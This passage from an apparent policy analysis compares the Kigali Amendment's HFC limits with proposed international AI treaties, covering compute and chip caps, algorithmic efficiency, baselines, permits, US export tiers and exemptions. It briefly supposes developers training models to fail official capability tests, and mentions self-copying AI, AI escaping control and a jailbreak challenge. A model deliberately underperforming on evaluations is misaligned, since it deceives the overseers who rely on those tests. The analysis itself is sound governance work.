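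Two of these works cite the ozone treaties as precedents. Finke points out that the Vienna Convention committed governments to research and left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would impose the limits immediately and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later. Scher and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for binding private companies through domestic law, because the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry it out. The main limits in both proposals apply to each training run, wherever it takes place, and neither adopts Kigali's system of national totals that shrink by set percentages.

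### Three units compared with CO2-equivalent tonnes

| Unit | Can officials count it? | Can they add it up across countries? | Does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Yes, from production and trade records | Yes | Closely, and the relationship is stable |
| FLOP per training run | Yes, at monitored sites | Yes, but the total means little | Fairly well, but the relationship changes every year |
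| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Yes at large sites, with difficulty at small ones | Yes | Loosely |
| Measured capability | Only once a model exists, and imprecisely | No | Best in principle |

An inspector can estimate a run's FLOP from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They let clusters of that size go unmonitored partly because a banned run would take impractically long.

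The rule is weaker if developers can link many small clusters over the internet. A hundred such clusters could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft forbids this, but to enforce the ban, inspectors would have to find undeclared clusters.

It can also be unclear which operations belong to a run. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT. This early model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A limit on each run would count only that 3 per cent for the small model, even though it could not have been made without the larger one.

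Adding up FLOP is easy, but the total is a poor measure of danger. A tonne of HFC-134a causes the same warming whether it leaks from one factory or a million fridges. But a thousand training runs of 10²¹ FLOP, which together use as much compute as one run of 10²⁴, would produce a thousand weak models instead of one much stronger model. A national FLOP budget would therefore still need a cap on the size of each run.

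More training compute tends to produce more capable models, but Scholefield and colleagues note that this is a pattern researchers have observed, not a scientific law. Like many others, they treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely.

### Chips as a national quantity

Chips are the unit most like HFCs. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and officials can convert different chips into H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues define as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip's speed relative to an H100 serves the same purpose as a gas's GWP.

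Large clusters are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. Errors in a national count would therefore come mostly from small sites. These errors would matter less for the national total than for detecting secret training.

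HFC limits cover new supply each year, but chips keep working for years, so a chip limit would have to cap either all the chips in use or the number of new ones added. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let the United States and China jointly limit the world's annual chip production, but it doesn't divide that total among countries.

A cap on chips also wouldn't prevent a dangerous training run by itself. At half its top speed, one H100 performs about 1.6 × 10²² 16-bit operations a year. A country with a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 1,600 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or a single run 1,600 times as large. It could also use all of its chips to run customer-service chatbots. These uses carry very different risks even though they involve the same number of chips.

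Counting only a chip's speed also misses some improvements. Epoch AI reported on its *Publications* page in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. A country that replaced old chips with new ones but kept its H100-equivalents constant could probably still run more agents.

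### The case for and against capability tests

A limit on capability would come closest to the actual concern. Finke's examples include AI systems that can copy themselves without help or carry out cyberattacks of a certain difficulty. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, and safe uses that need a lot of compute would not need exemptions. Scher and colleagues say they would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it.

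Testing a model only after it has been trained may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes that a model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a model proved dangerous in testing, its owner could delete it, but other governments could not be sure that no copy remained. Developers could test a model during training and stop early, but a dangerous ability might still appear between tests.

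The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a question's wording can substantially change a model's score. They also cite the British AI safety institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom they discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions is not the same as helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial could persuade governments to act, but it would be far too slow to repeat for every new model.

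Developers now want high scores, and Epoch AI warns that some train models to do well on particular tests. If a treaty banned models with high scores, developers would want low scores and could train a model to do badly on the official test.

Tests also stop being useful quickly. Once the best models answer almost every question correctly, a benchmark can no longer show which is better. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that benchmarks reach this point too soon to capture long-run trends. Kigali's last step comes 31 years after governments agreed on it. Over such a period, governments would have to replace an AI treaty's tests many times, and agree each time on how scores on the new test compare with the old limit.

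*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale. Basing a limit on such a scale would make it easier to replace individual tests, but a model can have a lower overall score and still be stronger in the ability that matters. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164. An overall limit of 165 would have banned Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 was better at a skill that could speed up AI development.

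Capability scores also can't be added up like tonnes of gas. Two models that each score 80 are not equivalent to one that scores 160, so a treaty could cap each model's score but couldn't set a national quota. For now, capability tests seem more useful for deciding where to set a compute limit than for replacing it.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

The biggest problem with FLOP as a unit is that developers keep learning to do more with them. Researchers describe this with the idea of effective compute, which is the number of FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months:

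*Effective limit* = original limit × 2^(*t*/*h*)

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Five years contain 7.5 such periods, so a fixed compute limit in the treaty would effectively grow about 180-fold (2^7.5).

Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they vary widely. In Epoch AI's 2026 article, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, or halves every 3.6 months. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

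| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Growth of a fixed limit in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6× | 18 months | 10× |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 12 months | 32× |
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 2.8× | 8 months | 180× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 2.1 months | 310 million× |
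| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | 2 months | 780 million× |

None of the five-year figures is a reliable forecast, because a small error in the yearly rate compounds into a large one over five years. The figures differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Gundlach's figure holds training data and model size constant. Better data would help a developer stay under a compute cap just as much as a better algorithm would, so this figure is too low for setting a treaty limit. MIRI's estimate tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, which is close to what a developer under a cap would try to build. But MIRI campaigns for strict limits, and its result depends partly on subjectively chosen weights.

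Efficiency gains would quickly undermine a compute threshold, even at the rate that is Ho's best guess. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer could build an equally capable model within the limit after about seven months. At Ho's rate, with the compute needed halving every eight months, it would take sixteen months.

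A cap might slow this progress, because most efficiency gains may appear only as developers scale up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more compute in larger runs. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

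This result is encouraging for anyone designing a cap, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result depends on extending their trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that models improved considerably in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data played a large part. A treaty therefore shouldn't rely on the cap itself to prevent the cap's erosion.

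Setting limits as percentages of a baseline wouldn't solve the problem either. Percentages protect Kigali's limits from a uniform change in GWPs, but an AI baseline would count operations that developers performed with older methods. A country held to 100 per cent of its 2026 FLOP could still train much stronger models in 2031.

### Compute spent after the first training run

Developers first train a model on a very large body of data. They then train it further, for example to follow instructions or reason through problems, in a stage called post-training. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether a threshold should include the compute used in post-training. A limit that excluded it would give developers an obvious way to keep improving models.

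Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Governments can't recall the many models that are already openly available, but they can restrict large changes to them. The draft applies the limit to each run and doesn't specify whether several runs on the same model are added together. Two runs of 6 × 10²² FLOP would each be under the limit but together exceed it. Both are large enough to need approval, so inspectors could refuse the second, but a cumulative limit would be clearer.

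A training limit doesn't count the operations used to run a finished model, yet reasoning models often do better on hard problems if they can run for longer. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, with algorithms contributing about a threefold improvement. A country could therefore get better results from its existing models without training new ones.

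A cap on chips would cover some of this, because running models takes chips too. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results required a great deal of compute, only large, monitored clusters could produce them. If a few chips were enough, governments would have to monitor very small clusters and what people did on them. Barnett argues that preventing dangerous models from being trained would be much easier than controlling their use afterwards.

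### Whether scheduled revisions would be enough

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can revise GWPs without new ratifications, and an AI treaty could let its members revise a FLOP limit in a similar way. But a FLOP limit would go out of date much faster. The Protocol's 2007 GWP for HFC-134a is still only about 7 per cent too low, while a FLOP limit would loosen by that much in about eleven days if Ho's best guess is right.

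An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year. If an AI limit loosened tenfold a year, that would be too slow to prevent a tenfold loosening between adjustments, and Miotti's yearly review would allow the same loosening. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would keep the loosening between revisions to about 50 per cent.

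Scher and colleagues propose an even faster process, in which the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is fast enough to keep up with steady progress, but every lasting revision would need the approval of two rivals, either of which might benefit from a looser limit.

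Governments could avoid repeated votes by writing a falling limit into the treaty, as they did for HFCs, but nobody knows how steeply an AI limit should fall. If the limit fell tenfold a year, after five years it would be about 400 times stricter than intended if efficiency had improved threefold a year, and about 3,000 times too loose if efficiency had improved fiftyfold a year.

Regular measurements would be a better guide. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could test models from approved runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see what developers could achieve at each level of compute. This approach would be countable, like FLOP, and have some of the relevance of capability tests. But the draft restricts those runs to approved techniques, so the tests would miss any improvement that a developer kept secret.

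Sudden advances would be hard to account for in any schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Another breakthrough could suddenly make a limit far too loose, and revising it later wouldn't undo any training done in the meantime.

A limit also becomes impractical to enforce if it falls too low. To offset tenfold yearly progress, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10¹⁹ after five years. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about ten minutes, and a single H100 in under three hours. Inspectors could not realistically watch every computer capable of such a run. Finke's plan to raise the cap in steps would reach this point sooner, because even an unchanged cap lets AI advance.

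For this reason, Barnett and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training algorithms, which help developers get around a limit on compute. Kigali needed no such rule because better refrigerants help countries meet their limits. Restricting research would be costly and hard to verify, though Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview many of them. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes.

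Restrictions on human researchers would also matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves. There are early signs that AI is speeding up software development. According to Epoch AI, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier.

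## Baselines, timetables and exemptions in an AI limit

After governments decide what to count, they must decide how much each country may have. The Kigali Amendment limits each country to a percentage of its own baseline. This method would work badly for AI if the reference years were still in the future.

Suppose a country has 10 units of compute when governments sign a treaty, and the treaty sets its baseline as its average over the next three years. If the country has 20, 30 and 40 units in those years, its baseline is 30, and a 50 per cent cut leaves it with 15 units, more than it had at signing. If the baseline were the 10 units it had at signing, the same cut would leave it with 5.

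Future reference years also gave countries an incentive to buy extra HFCs, but HFC use was growing more slowly than computing capacity. At 10 per cent a year, average use over three future years is 21 per cent above the starting level, so a 50 per cent cut from that average still leaves a country 39 per cent below the starting level. Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the three-year average is nine times the starting level, and a country that cut by half would still have 4.5 times the compute it started with.

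The incentive to build up would also be stronger than it was for HFCs. An extra tonne of HFC counts in only one reference year, but a chip bought at the start of the first year would still count in the second and third, so one extra unit would raise the country's baseline by a full unit and its later limit by half a unit. And while Chinese companies sold HFCs at a loss to win quota, AI companies already want more chips regardless of quota.

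The cut itself would be harder to make than a cut in HFCs. HFC limits apply to new supply, so working fridges can stay on. A country with 40 units of chips and a limit of 15 would have to turn most of them off or wait for them to wear out. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years. If a fifth of the original 40 units wore out each year and the country replaced none, it would have 16 left after three years.

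### Past years, equal shares or one ceiling

Using past years as the baseline would remove the incentive to build up, if governments chose those years before anyone expected a limit. Many developing countries had no usable HFC records for past years. Chip records should be easier to find because few companies make and distribute chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting those companies' sales records for the previous few years.

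The objection to past years is that they preserve the existing order. Take three countries that start with 80, 10 and 0 units, and suppose that they would average 140, 30 and 4 units over three future years:

| Rule | Country with 80 | Country with 10 | Country with 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of past compute | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Half of the average over three future years | 70 | 15 | 2 | 87 |
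| Equal shares of 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |

If the baseline were set from past years, the third country could never own any AI chips. If it were set from future years, the three countries would together have 87 units after a "50 per cent cut", down from 90.

Equal shares would give the third country an allowance it couldn't use at first and make the largest country give up 65 of its 80 units. If countries could trade their shares, the largest would probably buy some back, and the rule would mostly move money from rich countries to poor ones. Equal shares per country also wouldn't reflect population, while equal shares per person would give India far more than the United States. The leading country would be unlikely to accept either rule.

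Governments could also negotiate the shares directly, as they did for battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, because it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of ships. It is a less encouraging precedent for unequal shares, because Japan, which was allowed three fifths of the American tonnage, gave notice in 1934 to end the treaty after it failed to win parity.

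A single ceiling on training runs avoids the question of national shares. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, every country faces the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, so a country can't raise its limit by building more data centres. This is a big advantage, but the rule isn't neutral, because companies that have already trained larger models may keep running them and countries keep the chips they have. Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

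Some proposals would let only a shared institution exceed a ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No country would formally get a larger share than another, but governments would still have to agree on who runs the laboratory and who may use its models.

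### Auctioned permits

Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

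Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 0.8 permits per unit of compute, so the permits would cover 125 units if it bought them all. They would cover only 80 units if a careless developer with a multiplier of 1.25 bought them all. The multiplier rewards spending on safety, but it also makes the total amount of compute depend on the evaluators, whose tests can't yet certify a model as safe.

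An auction raises money and doesn't reward companies for past buildup. Christoph would spend some of the money on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Kigali's Multilateral Fund depends on government contributions, so a fund that AI developers paid into directly could be easier to sustain.

Christoph cites the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, as a precedent. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent, partly because of other climate policies. An AI regulator might have less time to correct an early mistake, because a model trained under a loose cap would still exist after the cap was tightened.

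Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up runs to stay below the threshold for high-stakes work. But trading could also let one developer buy all 100 permits and use them for a single enormous run. A permit market would therefore need a limit on the size of each run, as a national FLOP budget would.

### Whether some countries could start later

Kigali's later dates for developing countries allow some extra warming, but only in proportion to the HFCs those countries use. HFCs do about the same damage wherever they leak, so a country with a later date and 5 per cent of the world's consumption can undo only about 5 per cent of the benefit. Substitutes also tend to get cheaper while that country waits.

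Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a different kind of danger, and that its creation by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, restraint in a hundred countries can't make up for one dangerous training run in another. The harm would spread beyond the country that caused it, and other people could copy the model.

The available delay is also very short. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. The four-year gap between Kigali's two developing-country groups is longer than any of these periods. A country with no large data centre today could build one during a gap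 that long, since the fastest project Finke mentions took about four months.

A treaty can do a great deal of good even if one country joins late, though the harm from the delay depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that ten countries train advanced models and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Over five years, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a treaty removes the risk in nine countries and the tenth joins five years late, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent, all of it from the late country.

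This result changes if developers move from the nine countries to the tenth. It also changes if a catastrophe is almost certain once anyone reaches a particular level of ability, as the preamble of Scher and colleagues' draft assumes. In that case, the nine countries gain only the time that the tenth needs to reach that level.

The case for later dates is stronger if the main dangers are gradual. Scher and colleagues list several that they think humanity could probably survive, including mass surveillance, propaganda and economic disruption from rapid automation. Such harms tend to grow as people use AI more, so a poor country with few chips would add little to them. If it is short of doctors and teachers, it might also lose the most by waiting for AI. And it could learn from countries that had regulated earlier.

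Even then, the comparison with HFCs is loose. A factory can often replace one refrigerant with another that cools just as well, but a country that gives up a stronger AI model has to use a weaker one. Some gradual harms, such as job losses, also fall mostly within one country, whose government could address them through national law. An international limit makes more sense for harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, or that each government would address only if its rivals did.

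A limit on training runs would be a poor tool for gradual harms. Scholefield and colleagues leave effects on jobs and global inequality out of their review because the proposals they discuss, mostly compute thresholds, don't directly apply to those effects. A limit on chips in use would come closer to addressing them.

The sensible compromise is to set different dates for different duties. A ceiling on large training runs should start on the same date in all countries, or at least in those that have the necessary chips or could soon buy them. Poorer countries could get more time to register small clusters or to meet a national limit on chips.

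Deadlines could also vary by data centre size instead of by country. Scher and colleagues' draft gives every country 120 days to bring its larger clusters under monitoring. They also discuss an alternative that would cover sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would cover the largest sites first but give states more opportunity to hide smaller ones.

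### The American country tiers of 2025

The United States has already tried to divide countries into groups with different compute limits. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the framework took effect on 13 January, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

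The rule treated licence applications in three ways, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains:

| Destination | Treatment of licence applications |
|---|---|
| Named allies | Presumed approval |
| China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | Presumed denial |
| All other countries | Presumed approval up to a national quota for 2025–2027, then presumed denial |

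The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. An H100 scores 15,824, so each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the US government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

The quotas were a crude form of equal shares, set without regard to a country's population, needs or existing plans. India and Iceland, both in the middle group, had the same quota, which came to one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 Indians or every eight Icelanders.

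The framework did avoid the problem of future baselines, because a country couldn't raise its quota by importing more. Exports counted toward the quota from 1 January 2025, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, so rushing orders in before the May deadline would have used it up early. BIS said it wanted to give industry a three-year roadmap but set no quantities for later years, whereas Kigali gave companies three decades of limits in advance.

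The national quotas were also less strict than they looked, because chips owned by companies that BIS had authorised to run data centres abroad would not count against the host country's quota. A country could therefore have had far more than 50,000 H100-equivalents, as long as authorised companies owned the rest.

This fits the rule's purpose, which was only partly to limit AI. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The United States put no limit on its own chips. Under the Kigali Amendment, by contrast, the countries that wanted HFC limits accepted the earliest and strictest ones themselves, which gave the others a better reason to agree.

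The quotas never restricted anyone. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told officials not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Industry and several American allies had also objected to it.

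BIS sent a replacement rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it within weeks, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind most of the 2025 rule until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The interim final rule still treats countries differently. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts many American-owned customers. Morrison Foerster mentions no new national quotas.

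Meanwhile, the government had loosened its policy on China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with a case-by-case review. Under one condition, which works like a moving baseline, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. A company that sells 100,000 chips of one model in the United States may send up to 50,000 to China. The allowance for that model shrinks without new negotiation if American customers switch to a newer one, but it doubles if American demand doubles.

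This history shows how fragile country groups are when one country sets them, though not that they are unworkable for AI, since the government abandoned the quotas before they could be tested. The next American administration was able to drop the rule within four months, and the countries in the middle group had little reason to defend it. Kigali's groups are arguably just as arbitrary, but their members agreed to them, and removing a country from a favourable group requires the other parties' agreement.

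### Fixed dates and conditions

Kigali's limits tighten on dates that governments set in 2016. The AI proposals by Finke and by Scher and colleagues start with a strict limit and would relax it once AI is safer. Nobody can predict when that will be, so both would loosen the limit when set conditions are met.

Such conditions have little precedent. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified which achievements would end it. Most include only rules for how a country can leave. Finke therefore rates possible conditions on four qualities: how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

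| Basis for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

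A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the limit would expire then whether or not AI had become safe. Developers could spend the last year buying chips and preparing data, then start training as soon as the limit ended.

An absence of incidents under a strict limit sounds more relevant, but it is weak evidence about what would happen without the limit. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents deliberately. Some data on incidents do exist. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

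Progress in safety is the most important condition and the hardest to specify. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people did so within five days. Under a treaty that required models to "resist attack", this model could have passed or failed depending on the test used. Kigali's deferral clause for group 2 is similarly vague because it left its growth threshold undefined.

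A council of experts could decide instead. Finke warns that governments might not accept its judgement, because they may be more or less cautious than the council or weigh unemployment against extinction differently. In Finke's own plan, governments have the final say, and the conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions of their own, such as a field of safety research with a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also sketch six stages, none with a date:

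1. The United States and China make a joint declaration and start sharing information.
2. They tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential reports once a year.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement, including the ban on large runs, takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
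6. The world builds superintelligence using the solutions they have found.

The restrictions tighten through stage four and loosen only at stage six. Like the Vienna Convention, the plan puts research before limits. The sequence is hypothetical, and one risk is that AI could become dangerous during the first three stages, while training is still unrestricted.

The designs differ most in what happens if governments can't agree. Under Kigali, the next cut takes effect anyway. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, so its limits stay in place until both the United States and China accept a change. In Finke's plan, the limits could lapse after five years, so a government that wanted to resume unrestricted development could refuse to extend them. Finke suggests that the consent of a smaller group of countries could be enough for an extension, which would reduce this danger but not remove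 it.

Continuing the limit by default seems the better choice, because governments are most likely to disagree when the evidence of safety is weak. But fewer governments may join an agreement that a rival can keep in force indefinitely. Both proposals therefore let countries leave. Finke would require four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a large data centre has been built so far. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing country hand over or disable its large chip clusters, a condition few governments would accept lightly.

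### Exemptions for medicine and safety research

Scher and colleagues' draft allows its technical body to exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe, though either the United States or China could veto an exemption. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft lists exempt purposes, much as Kigali's hot-country exemption lists types of air conditioner, and could face the same difficulties.

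Medicine has a real claim to an exemption. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned it unless it was exempt. Inspectors could also check a model's purpose more easily than customs officers can check a refrigerant's, since officers can't tell where a cylinder will end up. Under the draft, inspectors would see the code and data before training started, so they could confirm that a model learns only from protein sequences or medical scans.

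They could not do this for a chatbot that advises doctors, because such a model learns from general text and could also write software, whatever its developer says it is for. An exemption should therefore depend on the training data and the type of model, not its intended use. Even a narrow biological model might help someone design a dangerous virus, so inspectors would need to test for that too.

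The other lessons of the hot-country exemption are easy to apply to medical models. An applicant should have to show that no existing model can do the job, just as applicants for essential uses had to show that recycled gas wouldn't be enough. The exemption should cover a stated number of FLOP and expire on a fixed date. The developer should also give something up, perhaps by publishing its results or letting hospitals in poorer countries use the model at cost. Without these conditions, companies would have a strong incentive to label other large models as medical.

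Most safety research wouldn't need an exemption. Researchers who test a finished model or study how it works internally don't have to train a new one, and dozens of models above the limit already exist. The difficult case is a researcher who wants to train a more powerful model to study it. The argument for allowing this is serious, because safety methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. But the exempt training run could create the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent, even if the researcher's intentions are good.

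If governments allow such runs, a shared laboratory like the one in Bilge's draft is probably the best place for them. Inspectors would have one site to watch, and the draft's upper ceiling would limit the size of each run. Finke points out that a joint project could become powerful compared with any single country, so governments would want firm control over who could copy its models.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably ask for exemptions as well. Scher and colleagues propose less intrusive inspections for them, with more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but would hold them to the same training limit. This is the right approach, because other countries could not check a secret exemption.

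## Trade rules for AI chips, cloud computing and models

The Kigali Amendment bans trade in one kind of good, bulk HFCs, with countries that have not joined. An AI agreement could restrict trade in four things: chipmaking machines, chips, rented computing, and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

A trade ban works best on a good that few countries supply, that customs officers can check at the border, and that countries outside the agreement can't replace.

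| | Main suppliers | Can customs watch it? | Could an outsider replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chipmaking machines | One Dutch company | Yes | Probably not before 2030 |
| AI chips | Mostly American designs made in Taiwan | Yes, but smugglers can hide them | China partly, most countries not at all |
| Rented computing | Mostly American companies | No | Only with its own chips |
| Model weights | Mostly American and Chinese developers | No | Yes, by downloading published models |

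The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. Each machine is about the size of a bus and is installed by ASML's engineers, so smuggling one would be very hard. American export controls already keep these machines out of China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect that Chinese versions probably won't arrive until after 2030.

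The chips come from a few companies too. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips used a process that probably only two or three TSMC plants could run. Two or three companies also dominated the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly. A ban would therefore need only a handful of governments to cooperate, but all of them would have to, including Taiwan's, South Korea's and the Netherlands'.

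### China's own chips

China is the only country close to having a separate supply of AI chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei, its leading chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has half the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and a seventh that of the newer B300. In total, Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and they expect it to remain around four years behind until 2030.

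Huawei looks much stronger in market reports. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, or 28 per cent of the market, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But in these figures a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. Li reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the domestic market, though not in training the most advanced models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026).

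Huawei's output could also rise faster than Somala and Bye expect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older forecast by SemiAnalysis, put the advanced capacity of Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year. If that is right, something other than processor manufacturing, perhaps memory, is limiting Huawei's output, and fixing it could raise output quickly.

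### Chip sales in Scher and colleagues' draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has different rules for chips and for the equipment that makes them:

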